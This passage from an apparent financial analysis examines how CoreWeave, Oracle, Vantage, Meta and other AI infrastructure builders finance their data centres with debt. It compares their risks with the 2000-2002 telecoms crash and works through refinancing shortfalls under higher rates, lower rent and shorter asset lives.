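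If prices fell 44%, the size of Amazon's 2025 cut, the next customer would pay $224 million a year and CoreWeave would be $96 million a year short. The parent could cover the shortfall with the $80 million a year it kept during the first contract, unless it had already spent that money on more chips. As a precaution, lenders finance only 70% of the chips' cost in DDTL 5.5, compared with up to 90% in DDTL 4.0, and the parent guarantees the loan.

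### What happens if a customer defaults, delays or leaves

At the start of 2025 a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts. By the end of the year no customer made up more than about 35%, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. The average contract had lengthened from four years to five. The backlog has since doubled, to $132.5 billion. CoreWeave's largest customers include Meta and OpenAI.

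A more varied backlog does not diversify each loan. Lenders reportedly advanced 90% of equipment costs on Microsoft's contracts under DDTL 2.1 and 75% on OpenAI's, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026). DDTL 3.0 depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, revenue from Meta would go first to the lenders whose loans are secured on Meta's contracts. Only the surplus would reach the parent company, which could use it to support the OpenAI loans it guarantees.

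A default would probably unfold in stages. DDTL 3.0 has a cash trap that names OpenAI and keeps spare cash in the subsidiary when specified problems arise. The lenders would next claim on the parent's guarantee, where they have one. If that failed, they could take the chips and rent them to someone else. How much they recovered would depend on why the customer had failed. OpenAI is also Oracle's largest AI customer, so its default could put a lot of computing capacity on the market at once.

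Delays are more common than defaults and can also cost CoreWeave money. Customers have to pay only once it delivers, but the newer loans have fixed repayment schedules. In November 2025 the company lowered its revenue forecast because a developer was late with a data centre. In the example, a six-month delay after repayments had begun would mean the parent had to find $100 million to pay the lenders. CoreWeave reduces this risk by starting repayments later, and under DDTL 4.0 repayments begin site by site.

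The parent is also exposed if a customer renegotiates. Under DDTL 2.1, some repayments stay the same even if the customer later negotiates a lower price or a shorter contract, unless the lenders agree to reduce them. Any discount that CoreWeave gives a struggling customer therefore comes out of the parent's cash.

The parent's noteholders bear much of the risk in each case. They have a claim on the cash left after the delayed-draw lenders are paid, and the parent's guarantees can reduce that cash further. This helps explain why investors in a Meta-backed CoreWeave loan accept about 7% while buyers of the company's bonds want 16%. CoreWeave's landlords are also exposed. Applied Digital, which builds data centres, has about $11 billion that depends on CoreWeave, according to Faisal.

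### Nvidia's guarantees and circular financing

Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, owns some of its shares and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Critics call this circular financing, because money from a supplier helps a customer buy the supplier's products. In January 2026 Nvidia paid $2 billion for new CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. Those shares were worth about $0.9 billion at the 20 November price.

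The promise to buy unsold capacity covers up to $6.3 billion through April 2032. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about $1.2 billion a year, or 8% of CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter revenue. It would help if one mid-sized customer left, but it would not replace the revenue from OpenAI or Meta.

Such a guarantee helps lenders because Nvidia is much stronger financially than any neocloud, and because it knows the chips and could find other users for them. But as with Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own business was weak. By November its agreements with neoclouds totaled $32 billion, and a general slump could require it to pay on many of them in the same year.

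Nvidia, whose agreements with neoclouds were worth $36 billion in July, has become more cautious. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it would take "a very strong look" at which companies it helps to finance. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive on 23 November (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026), may take a different view. On 19 November Senator Mark Warner introduced the AUDIT AI Act, which would make public companies disclose major AI financing arrangements. He cited Nvidia's backing of its own customers as a systemic risk.

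Some customers also invest in CoreWeave. Jane Street, a trading firm that rents computing power from CoreWeave, invested $1 billion in April 2026, according to CoreWeave (2026). CoreWeave does not have to repay such investments, but they make it depend on the same companies for revenue and capital, so it could lose both at once.

### What neoclouds paid to borrow in autumn 2026

The cost of borrowing in the autumn depended mainly on whose credit backed the debt. The table uses figures from Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026) and *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). For comparison, it includes two borrowers that are not neoclouds. SpaceX is leasing chips, and Fermi is developing power plants and a data-centre campus in Texas.

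| Borrowing | Cost | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, planned loan | 7% to 7.5% | A contract with Meta |
| SpaceX, chip lease of up to $51.3bn | 8.28% | SpaceX's own credit |
| CoreWeave, loan against contracts, September | 9.12% | Money owed under customer contracts |
| Fermi, equipment loans in 2026 | 12.3% to 16.9% | Turbines and other equipment |
| CoreWeave, existing bonds, November | About 16% | Cash left over at the parent |

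CoreWeave's planned loan would raise about $4.5 billion and cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost. Lenders were therefore still willing to make well-backed loans in late November, at rates not far above those of the spring. Investors can also now trade one of CoreWeave's chip loans. DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan from May, was the first that banks syndicated publicly, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Trading widens the pool of lenders but also gives them a public price to compare with any new loan.

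Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has relied more on unsecured convertible notes. In September 2025 it sold notes paying 1.00% interest, due in 2030, and others paying 2.75%, due in 2032. The annual interest is much lower than on CoreWeave's loans, but Nebius must repay the notes in one sum unless investors convert them into shares. Both companies said in November that they could not supply all the computing power customers wanted. Sirois (2026), in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*, suggests that how each company finances its growth may determine which copes better once cheap funding runs out.

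Nscale, a privately held British neocloud, raised $3.36 billion from convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). In September it filed to list its shares, but it had not set a price range by mid-October. Without a listing, noteholders would have no public market for any shares they receive and would be more likely to want cash. Firmus, another data-centre operator backed by Nvidia, withdrew a planned $5 billion listing in Australia on 8 October because of market conditions.

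In early December, several companies' financing still depended on Nvidia. Nvidia's planned $1 billion payment to Nscale was due around 16 November, but neither company had confirmed it. ZanKore had a $3.1 billion loan that depended on Nvidia agreeing to buy unsold capacity, and ZanKore and Nvidia had not finished the terms. Core Scientific, a data-centre company, had drawn $925 million on a one-year bridge loan, so it will have to refinance that debt much sooner than CoreWeave has to refinance its bonds.

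## The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002: an earlier debt-financed build-out

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build networks ahead of demand, much as CoreWeave and its rivals do now. Dozens of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2002, even though long-term interest rates were falling and the largest had years left before most of their bonds came due.

### Borrowing to lay fibre

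The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to competition, and new companies raced to build their own networks. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that changes in technology and regulation made the market very hard to forecast, and that most forecasts were badly wrong. In the five years after the Act, companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks.

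A particularly damaging forecast came from WorldCom, which carried much of the country's internet traffic. Its executives said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

Many companies also built on the same routes. Richard Thayer, a telecoms consultant, told Gerena that firms in Washington, D.C., laid fibre "next to what was put there last month", until the mayor temporarily halted the digging. New equipment also let each strand carry many more signals at once, so capacity grew even without new fibre. In 2001 Merrill Lynch estimated that companies were using less than 3% of the country's long-distance fibre capacity, and wholesale prices on busy routes collapsed.

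Some of the apparent demand came from the industry itself. Lucent, which made network equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young phone company that bought its products. Global Crossing and Qwest, two network owners, swapped capacity and booked the sales as revenue. The European Central Bank described a similar difficulty in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, which warned that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

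### How the bond market closed

After the Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, newer telecoms companies soon found it hard to sell shares to cover their losses. ICG Communications, a local phone company, went bankrupt in November 2000. Winstar followed in April 2001, after Lucent stopped lending to it. Each failure put more cheap capacity on the market and made investors less willing to lend to other telecoms companies.

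Stronger companies could still borrow for a while. WorldCom, which had an investment-grade rating, sold $11.9 billion of bonds in May 2001, the largest sale by an American company up to that time. Its 30-year bonds paid 8.25%. The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

### Global Crossing, WorldCom and Level 3

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a fibre network linking more than 200 cities worldwide. By January 2002 it owed $12.4 billion. Its main high-yield notes were not due until 2006 to 2009, but its earnings were too low. In October 2001 it warned that cash earnings for the quarter would be well under $100 million, when it had expected about $400 million. At 9%, interest on half of its debt would have been $140 million a quarter.

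Global Crossing's bank loans limited the time it had to make up that shortfall. Bank loans usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping earnings above a set level, and the banks can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks one. Global Crossing's banks agreed to waive the covenants until February 2002, but the company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January.

WorldCom looked much safer on paper. At the end of 2001 it reported $1.4 billion of cash and $30.2 billion of debt, only $0.2 billion of which was due within a year. Its reported operating cash flow of about $8 billion was just enough to cover its capital spending. But its revenue was weakening, and in May 2002 the rating agencies cut its credit rating to high yield. WorldCom drew $2.65 billion from a bank credit line and began negotiating for more.

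In June 2002 WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investment. The false entries inflated its profit but did not change its cash flow after capital spending. The banks would not lend to a company whose accounts they could not trust, and it filed for bankruptcy on 21 July. The fraud makes WorldCom an unusual case, but its shares had fallen from more than $60 in 1999 to 83 cents before the announcement.

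Level 3, which also built a national fibre network, survived. It had raised about $5 billion from shares and notes in early 2000, weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. At the end of 2001 it owed $6.2 billion, most of it due in 2008 or later, and held $1.5 billion in cash and securities. It cut capital spending from about $2.3 billion in 2001 to $0.2 billion in 2002. It also bought back $1.7 billion of its debt for about 43 cents on the dollar.

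| | Global Crossing | WorldCom | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $12.4bn | $30.2bn | $6.2bn |
| When it fell due | Main notes from 2006 | $0.2bn within a year | Mostly 2008 or later |
| Cash position | Earnings below interest | $1.4bn of cash; spending matched cash flow | $1.5bn of cash; spending cut by about 90% |
| Outcome | Bankrupt, January 2002 | Bankrupt, July 2002 | Survived |

Level 3 came close to failing anyway. In January 2002 it warned that it might break a covenant requiring minimum revenue. It then bought two software resellers, whose sales helped it meet the requirement, and in July it raised $500 million from three investors, including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. It returned to the bond market in 2003. Its shareholders fared much worse than its lenders, since the shares had fallen from about $130 to less than $5. In 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing.

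All three companies had long-dated debt, which gave them time, but only Level 3 had enough cash and few enough commitments to use that time. The other two failed years before their largest bond repayments were due. A maturity table for an AI company can be misleading in the same way if it omits the covenants on the company's bank loans.

### What lenders lost

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, calculated that 5.1% of American high-yield bonds by value defaulted in 2000, 9.8% in 2001 and 12.8% in 2002. Those rates cover every industry, and telecoms and cable companies accounted for roughly half of the 2002 defaults, so their rate was far higher. If they made up a quarter of the market, about a quarter of their bonds defaulted that year.

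Defaulted bonds traded at about 25 cents on the dollar in 2002, compared with a longer-run average of around 40. An investor who held the whole high-yield market that year therefore lost about 9.6% of principal to defaults.

Recoveries varied widely between companies. Holders of WorldCom's own bonds received new debt and shares worth about 36 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing's creditors were to get about 5 cents on the dollar under a deal agreed in August 2002. Two Asian companies would pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, and creditors would receive the remaining shares, $300 million in cash and $200 million of new notes. With the shares valued at the buyers' price, the creditors' package was worth about $660 million.

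Creditors recover less when a whole industry is in trouble, because the companies best able to use the assets are short of money too. Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan studied American defaults from 1982 to 1999 and estimated the difference at 10 to 15 cents on the dollar. A lender who seized a fibre network in 2002 had to sell it to rivals that already owned too much fibre. A lender who seized AI chips after a general fall in demand would have the same problem.

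### Treasury yields fell while borrowing costs rose

The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and Treasury yields fell too. Risky companies still paid more to borrow, because credit spreads widened by more than Treasury yields fell.

| | January 2000 | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Average high-yield spread | About 5 points | About 11 points |
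| Approximate cost of borrowing | 12% | 15% |

High-yield investors lost almost 10% of their principal that year, so the rates lenders charged were not excessive. Telecoms companies faced even higher rates, if they could borrow at all.

Lower Treasury yields could not have rescued Global Crossing. If lenders had replaced half of its debt at 6% instead of 9%, the interest on that half would have fallen from $140 million a quarter to $93 million. That would still have taken nearly all of its cash earnings, leaving almost nothing for the other half of the debt or for the network. Refinancing failed because revenue had fallen short, the fibre had lost its resale value and lenders no longer believed the forecasts.

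The Fed raised its policy rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, which probably helped to end the rise in share prices that new telecoms companies had relied on for funding. Falling rates later helped the survivors, including Level 3, to borrow again.

### How the AI build-out compares

The Federal Reserve said in its November 2026 financial stability report that the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms cycle, according to 樊. One important difference, it said, is that hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compares the AI boom with earlier ones in canals, railways and internet companies, all of which ended in a reversal of investment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

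Telecoms and fibre investment averaged 1.10% of GDP a year from 1996 to 2003, according to Huxiu's *美国砸10万亿美元梭哈AI？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's study. The study forecasts about 3.6% for AI, more than three times as much. Most of that spending has yet to happen, but the five largest builders' $800 billion in 2026 already equals about 2.5% of American GDP, though some of it is spent abroad. The Richmond Fed found in 2025 that AI investment had grown about as fast as telecoms investment did early in its boom, but from a notably higher level. The level is higher partly because the Fed's AI figures include software and a wide range of computers, while its telecoms figures cover only communications equipment.

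Most of the companies that laid the new fibre had no older business whose cash flow could support them. The largest spenders on the AI build-out do, and all except Oracle still owe less than a year's earnings. Quartz cites an estimate that the average investment-grade company owes almost three times its annual earnings.

That advantage has shrunk quickly. In November 2025 Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that AI firms had not relied heavily on debt, which might limit the damage if sentiment turned (WKZO). By Huxiu's figures, the five largest builders spent 69% of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2025 and will spend 113% in 2026. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, still said in August 2026 that the borrowing did not worry him much, because companies with high earnings were managing it (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar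 now*, 2026).

There were strong companies in 2000 too, but they did little to protect the newcomers' lenders. The regional phone companies kept earning money from local calls, and two of them later bought AT&T and what was left of WorldCom. Lenders to a neocloud benefit from a hyperscaler's cash only if the hyperscaler has signed a contract or a guarantee. The Fed notes that such promises, along with the chip makers' guarantees, leave the large companies more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, similarly find real earnings behind the largest public AI infrastructure companies but signs of a bubble in speculative data-centre projects.

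**Use of the capacity.** Most of the fibre sat unused in 2001, whereas AI companies in 2026 cannot meet demand. That is the best evidence against a repeat of the telecoms crash, but it is weak evidence about demand for capacity that will open in 2029 or 2030. Huxiu reports that AI revenue would have to grow by about 80% a year to absorb everything the industry plans to build. Growth of 50% a year would still be very fast, but after six years revenue would be only about a third of what 80% growth would produce, leaving a large glut.

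**Asset life.** Fibre lasts for decades, and companies eventually used much of what the bankrupt firms had laid. Most of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects to last about six years. A glut of chips would therefore clear sooner than the glut of fibre did, because owners could stop replacing them. But lenders would be worse off, because a chip they seized might be obsolete before demand recovered. The buildings and power connections last longer, as fibre does.

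The 10-year Treasury yield is about 5%, lower than at the peak of the telecoms boom, so high yields alone need not end the borrowing. But the Fed may have less room to cut rates than in 2001, when inflation was low enough for it to cut its policy rate eleven times. In 2026 it is raising rates during an oil shock, and if AI revenue disappointed while energy prices were still pushing up inflation, it might be slow to cut them. Weaker borrowers would then face credit spreads as wide as those of 2002 on top of Treasury yields that had not fallen.

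The telecoms crash caused heavy losses for bondholders but no banking crisis in the United States, and the recession of 2001 lasted eight months. A similar crash in AI would not have to cause a banking crisis either. Baily (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the late 1990s, argues with a co-author that an AI correction would not repeat 2008, because investors have financed AI differently.

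## When refinancing would fail, compared across the cases

The table compares the five present-day financings, assuming that Oracle continues to repay $7.6 billion a year and that CoreWeave's principal with no published repayment date falls due evenly over late 2026 and 2028 to 2030.

| Borrower | Principal due before 2030 | Rate | Repayment | Security | Rating | What must go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
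| Alphabet and Amazon | Alphabet about $15bn; Amazon $30bn to $45bn | Nearly all fixed | Bullet | None | Alphabet AA+ | Search, retail and cloud keep bringing in cash |
| Oracle | About $25bn | Mostly fixed | Bullet | None | BBB- at S&P | OpenAI pays, and free cash flow recovers by fiscal 2028 |
| Meta's Hyperion campus | Under $1bn | Fixed | Amortising | The campus, Meta's lease and its guarantee | A+ | Meta renews its lease or honours its guarantee |
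| Vantage's campuses for Oracle | $38bn, extendable to 2031 | Floating | Nearly all at the end | The campuses and Oracle's leases | Tenant is BBB- | Buildings open, Oracle pays, long-term lenders come forward |
| CoreWeave | About $23bn | Loans mostly floating, bonds fixed | Loans amortise, bonds are bullet | Chips and contracts for the loans, none for the bonds | One loan A3, bonds high yield | Customers pay, and chips keep their value |

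These borrowers must repay roughly $140 billion before 2030, about a fifth of the AI debt that the Federal Reserve counted in the first ten months of 2026. Lenders could refinance a sum of that size, and most of it has another source of repayment, such as advertising income or customer contracts. Vantage's $38 billion is the exception, because the rent it collects before late 2029 will pay off only a small part. The amount Vantage can refinance depends on how much debt the finished campuses can support.

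### How much debt an asset can carry

A lender who relies on one asset for repayment works backwards from the cash it produces. Dividing the annual cash flow by the required debt service coverage ratio gives the largest yearly payment the lender will count on. The loan is the sum that this payment can pay off, with interest, in the years available:

Debt = (annual cash flow ÷ coverage ratio) × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] ÷ r

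Here r is the annual interest rate and n is the number of years of repayment. The second half of the formula comes from adding up the payments. A payment P made t years from now pays off P/(1 + r)ᵗ of today's loan, so the loan D equals P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)ⁿ. Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) and subtracting the original equation cancels all but two terms on the right, which leaves rD = P − P(1 + r)⁻ⁿ. Dividing by r gives the formula.

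Suppose a data centre earns $100 million a year after running costs, lenders want a coverage ratio of 1.3, and a $700 million loan is about to mature. The lenders will allow debt payments of up to $76.9 million a year. With 15 years to repay at 6%, each dollar of yearly payment supports $9.71 of debt. The owner can therefore borrow $747 million, enough to repay the old loan with $47 million left over.

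| What changes | Cash flow | Rate | Years left | Debt supported | Shortfall on $700m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100m | 6% | 15 | $747m | None |
| Higher rate | $100m | 8% | 15 | $658m | $42m |
| Much higher rate | $100m | 9.5% | 15 | $602m | $98m |
| Lower rent | $75m | 6% | 15 | $560m | $140m |
| Shorter life | $100m | 6% | 8 | $478m | $222m |
| Higher rate and lower rent | $75m | 8% | 15 | $494m | $206m |
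| Higher rate and shorter life | $100m | 8% | 8 | $442m | $258m |
| Higher rate, lower rent and shorter life | $75m | 8% | 8 | $332m | $368m |

The rise in Treasury yields in 2026 would do little harm to this owner. The 10-year yield rose about 1.3 percentage points between February and October. If the loan rate rose by the same amount, from 6% to 7.3%, the data centre would support a new loan of $688 million. The owner would have to provide the remaining $12 million, less than 2% of the existing loan.

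A rate of 9.5% opens a gap of about a seventh of the loan. That rate is roughly a point above the high-yield market's average yield of 8.41% in mid-October, its highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Losing a quarter of the rent opens a larger gap even at the old rate, and cutting the asset's remaining life to eight years opens one more than twice as large.

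The effects multiply. The 8% rate leaves 88% of the original debt capacity, the lower rent leaves 75% of that, and the shorter life leaves 67% of what remains. All three together leave 44% of the original.

Lower rent, higher interest rates and higher required coverage ratios are likely to occur together. If rent fell by a quarter because customers needed less computing power, lenders would see more risk and ask for both a higher rate and a higher coverage ratio. At 8% and a coverage ratio of 1.5, the data centre earning $75 million a year could support only $428 million of debt. The shortfall would then be $272 million, almost twice what the lower rent would cause by itself.

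### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The ranking of the three dangers depends partly on the size of each shock. A 25% fall in cash flow is equivalent to a rise in the loan rate from 6% to about 10.8%, and cutting the remaining life to eight years is equivalent to a rise to about 13.8%. Treasury yields are very unlikely to rise that far, but credit spreads can. At 16%, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in November, the data centre would support $429 million of debt, less than in the lower-rent or shorter-life case. A yield that high mostly reflects investors' fear that rents will fall or chips will age quickly, so it is hard to treat as a separate shock.

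Whether an owner can refinance also depends on the size of the original loan. The $700 million loan is 94% of what the data centre could support at 6%, which leaves little room for higher rates or lower rent. An owner who had borrowed $600 million could refinance even at 9.5%, though a 25% fall in rent would still leave the owner $40 million short. Developers who borrow close to the limit while rates are low are most at risk of being unable to refinance when rates rise.

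Lenders can also create or close a shortfall by changing their terms. At 8%, the $42 million shortfall disappears if they accept a coverage ratio of 1.2, which raises the loan to $713 million. It also disappears if they let the owner defer repaying a fifth of the loan until the last day, although the owner must then find $141 million in year 15. If the lease raises the rent by 2% a year and the loan payments rise at the same rate, the data centre can support a loan of $738 million.

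Raising the required coverage ratio from 1.3 to 1.5 at a 6% interest rate cuts the loan to $647 million, about the same reduction as raising the rate by 2.3 points. A full building can therefore fail to refinance because lenders have become more cautious, even if its rent and Treasury yields haven't changed.

Interest rates matter much less for chips than for buildings. Raising the rate from 6% to 9.5% cuts the debt an asset can carry by 19% if it has 15 years left, but by only 7.5% if it has four. Losing one of those four years cuts it by 23%. Vantage's future lenders, who will have long leases on durable buildings, should worry more about rates than CoreWeave's lenders should. Lenders whose security is chips face a greater danger from an early fall in the chips' rental value.

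### Which gaps an owner would fill

A shortfall makes the refinancing fail only if nobody covers it. An owner who covers it keeps the cash left after payments on the new loan, which is $23.1 million a year in the example. An owner who wants a 12% return would value 15 years of that cash at $157 million, so paying $98 million to refinance at 9.5% is worthwhile.

If the rent has fallen by a quarter, the owner keeps only $17.3 million a year, worth $118 million at the same 12% return. That is less than the $140 million shortfall, so the owner would do better to hand the data centre to the lenders than to cover it. If the data centre has eight years of life left, the owner's share is worth $115 million, which is also less than the shortfall of $222 million.

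These calculations leave out the value of the land and the power connection after the loan is repaid, which could change a close decision. An owner who accepts a 9% return would also value the reduced cash at about $140 million and would have no clear reason to leave. But over a wide range of assumptions, owners have good reason to cover a gap caused by higher rates and much less reason to cover one caused by lost rent or a shorter life.

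The lenders then have to decide whether to take the asset or give the owner more time. With the rent down by a quarter, they could keep the 6% rate and collect the full $75 million a year, which would pay off the $700 million in about 14 years, just within the asset's life. At 8% it would take nearly 18 years. Where the asset has eight years left, even $100 million a year pays off no more than $621 million at 6%, so the lenders lose at least $79 million even if they give the owner more time.

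### What would have to go wrong for each borrower

Lenders to Alphabet and Amazon rely on the whole company, so the failure of one data centre would not stop either from refinancing. At the third-quarter pace, Alphabet's operating cash flow is about $169 billion a year, and its purchase commitments and maturing debt come to about $161 billion. If that cash flow fell by a fifth and suppliers held Alphabet to every contract, it would be about $26 billion a year short, before dividends. The cash it held at the end of 2025 would cover the shortfall for nearly five years. Alphabet would fail only if it suffered a deep and lasting loss of advertising income and could not sell bonds or shares. Amazon has more debt due before 2030 but similar protection from its older businesses.

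**Oracle.** The dangerous period begins in fiscal 2028, when Oracle will have spent most of the cash it has raised. If it only halved the $42 billion deficit that S&P forecast for fiscal 2027, it would need about $20 billion of new money. If it had also lost its investment-grade rating by then, it would have to raise that money through high-yield bonds and leveraged loans. JPMorgan expects these to supply about $70 billion a year to data centres, and Oracle would need more than a quarter of that.

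Oracle could probably still raise some of the money, but it would have to pay more for it. Its refinancing would fail if investors also refused to buy more of its shares and it could not slow its building programme. A missed payment by OpenAI would make all of these problems more likely at once, whereas a further rise in Treasury yields would raise Oracle's costs only gradually.

**Meta's Hyperion campus.** Beignet, the company that owes the bonds, has no large sum to refinance. Its bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay, or if Meta leaves and the price of the campus plus Meta's maximum guarantee payment is less than the debt. High yields make such a loss only slightly more likely.

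**Vantage.** If the $23.25 billion Texas loan is as large relative to the campus's cash flow as the $700 million loan in the example, the owners would have to put in $1.4 billion to refinance at 8% and about $3.2 billion at 9.5%. The higher amount is slightly more than the $3 billion that the investment firms behind the campus have committed.

Owners of a finished campus would have good reason to find that money, since Oracle would be paying them rent for more than a decade. Refinancing would fail if a campus were still unfinished when the last extension ran out in 2031, or if Oracle had stopped paying. It could also fail if too few long-term lenders could take on more Oracle debt, even if the building were full and Treasury yields were lower than today.

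**CoreWeave.** A chip loan fails only if the customer stops paying, a replacement customer pays too little, and the parent company cannot make up the difference. The parent could run short of cash even if no customer defaults, because the principal and interest due in 2027 will probably exceed its earnings. It needs customers to keep paying in advance and lenders to keep covering most of the cost of new chips.

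Investors' willingness to lend to companies like CoreWeave changes quickly. In June 2026 Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds at 7% to pay for a CoreWeave data centre, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). CoreWeave's own June bonds, sold at a yield of 9.675%, yielded about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). In late November Faisal put the company's unsecured 2031 notes at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%.

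The 10-year Treasury yield rose by less than a point between early June and its October peak, and had fallen back by late November, so almost all of the change in CoreWeave's yield came from its credit spread. A neocloud could have refinanced bonds maturing in June, but the same company might have found no buyers for new bonds in November. Lenders can therefore learn little from Treasury yields about whether a neocloud will be able to refinance when its bonds mature.

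### Remedies and their limits

Extending a loan suits a finished building whose rent covers the interest, but it postpones the refinancing, possibly to a worse date. If Vantage's loans run to late 2031, it might face more competition for lenders than in 2029. CoreWeave has $14.6 billion due in 2031 and 2032, and the five-year notes that other companies sold in 2026 also mature in 2031.

**New equity** works best for companies whose shares still sell well. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all turned to new equity in 2026. A company in trouble has to sell many more shares to raise the same amount. Cape Fear Advisors thought CoreWeave would need $4.5 billion by 2027. Raising that would have taken about 41 million shares at April's price of $109, and would take 114 million at the 20 November price. Investors who expect such a sale may push the price down before it happens.

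Weaker companies do have other funding options. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that analysts thought highly leveraged neoclouds such as CoreWeave had them, even as the price of CoreWeave's debt was falling again. Listing shares was a poor option that month because a Korean neocloud's shares sank on their debut. CoreWeave can still raise money against new contracts, but each contract it pledges leaves less for its bondholders.

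A borrower can sell assets to repay its debt only if someone else has the cash to buy them. In most years it should be able to sell a data-centre campus with a long lease to a strong tenant, though for less when yields are high. Used chips would be harder to sell in an industry-wide slump, as fibre was in 2002.

**Support from a stronger company** is reliable when a contract requires it. Meta has signed a guarantee for Hyperion, and Nvidia must buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity up to an agreed limit. Voluntary help is much less certain, because the stronger company will weigh the cost against the value of keeping a customer or a building. EconoTimes reports the Fed's view that large technology companies may absorb losses from weaker firms. This would protect some lenders, but the large companies would need more cash.

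**Cutting investment** is the cheapest remedy for an established company. Level 3 survived the telecoms crash largely because it cut capital spending by about 90% in a year. Alphabet can defer projects it has not yet contracted for, and Microsoft has even more room to cut. A developer with a half-built campus can cut little, because if it stopped work it would still owe interest but would collect no rent. CoreWeave would save a great deal by buying fewer chips, but its forecast revenue for 2027 depends on chips it has not yet installed.

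A spending cut by one company can also take away another company's income. If Microsoft or Meta let computing contracts lapse to save money, its own bondholders would see it as safer, but CoreWeave would lose the payments that support its loans.

### How one failed refinancing could spread

If, in late 2029, a developer could not replace the construction loan on a campus that Oracle rents for OpenAI, the effect on other borrowers would depend first on the cause. Lenders might treat a construction delay as one developer's problem. But if OpenAI had cut its payments, Oracle, Vantage and CoreWeave would all need to reassure lenders at the same time, because each depends on OpenAI for part of its income.

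Debt prices would fall before anyone else defaulted. The Vantage loans, the New Mexico loan and the Michigan campus debt total about $70 billion and all rely on Oracle's rent. If their prices dropped by 10 cents on the dollar, lenders would have a paper loss of about $7 billion. Any new Oracle-backed loan would then have to match the higher yield on the existing debt.

**Insurers.** Life insurers buy long-dated private debt, so they are natural candidates to refinance data-centre loans. If an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital held 5% of its assets in AI debt, a 20% fall in the value of that debt would cost it $1 billion, or a tenth of its capital. 樊 reports that the Fed still considers life insurers' leverage historically high. Because most policyholders cannot withdraw their money quickly, an insurer would probably stop buying new AI debt well before it had to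 sell what it owned.

**Private credit funds.** In the autumn, the share prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals and more money was leaving than arriving, according to 樊. Limits on withdrawals make a rush of forced sales less likely, but a fund that is using its cash to pay departing investors has less to lend to a developer with a maturing loan. Faisal reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about data-centre deals because they worry about credit quality.

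Banks both lend to these funds and pay them to take on risk. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly marketing portfolios of AI-related loans in November, and the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. Such deals reduce a bank's losses as long as the fund on the other side can pay. If the bank has also lent to that fund, part of the risk returns to the bank. The ECB discussed banks' reliance on sellers of this protection separately in its November *Financial Stability Review*.

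**Bond funds.** Investors in most bond funds can withdraw their money on any day, but data-centre bonds may take weeks to sell at a fair price. A fund facing withdrawals therefore tends to sell bonds that trade easily, such as those of Amazon or of a company with no link to AI. Those sales would raise borrowing costs even for companies outside the AI industry. The ECB warns that a fall in technology valuations could now reach credit markets too, because so much data-centre construction relies on loans and bonds, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the bank's review.

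**Government bonds.** In 2001 Treasury yields fell as the telecoms companies failed, which lowered one part of the cost of borrowing. A fall in AI shares might raise yields instead. The Bank of England warned that globally active investors who lost money on shares might sell government bonds to reduce their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the Fed's data begin in 2013, and a small number of funds account for most of it. If hedge funds sold Treasuries during an AI slump, yields could rise temporarily while credit spreads were widening.

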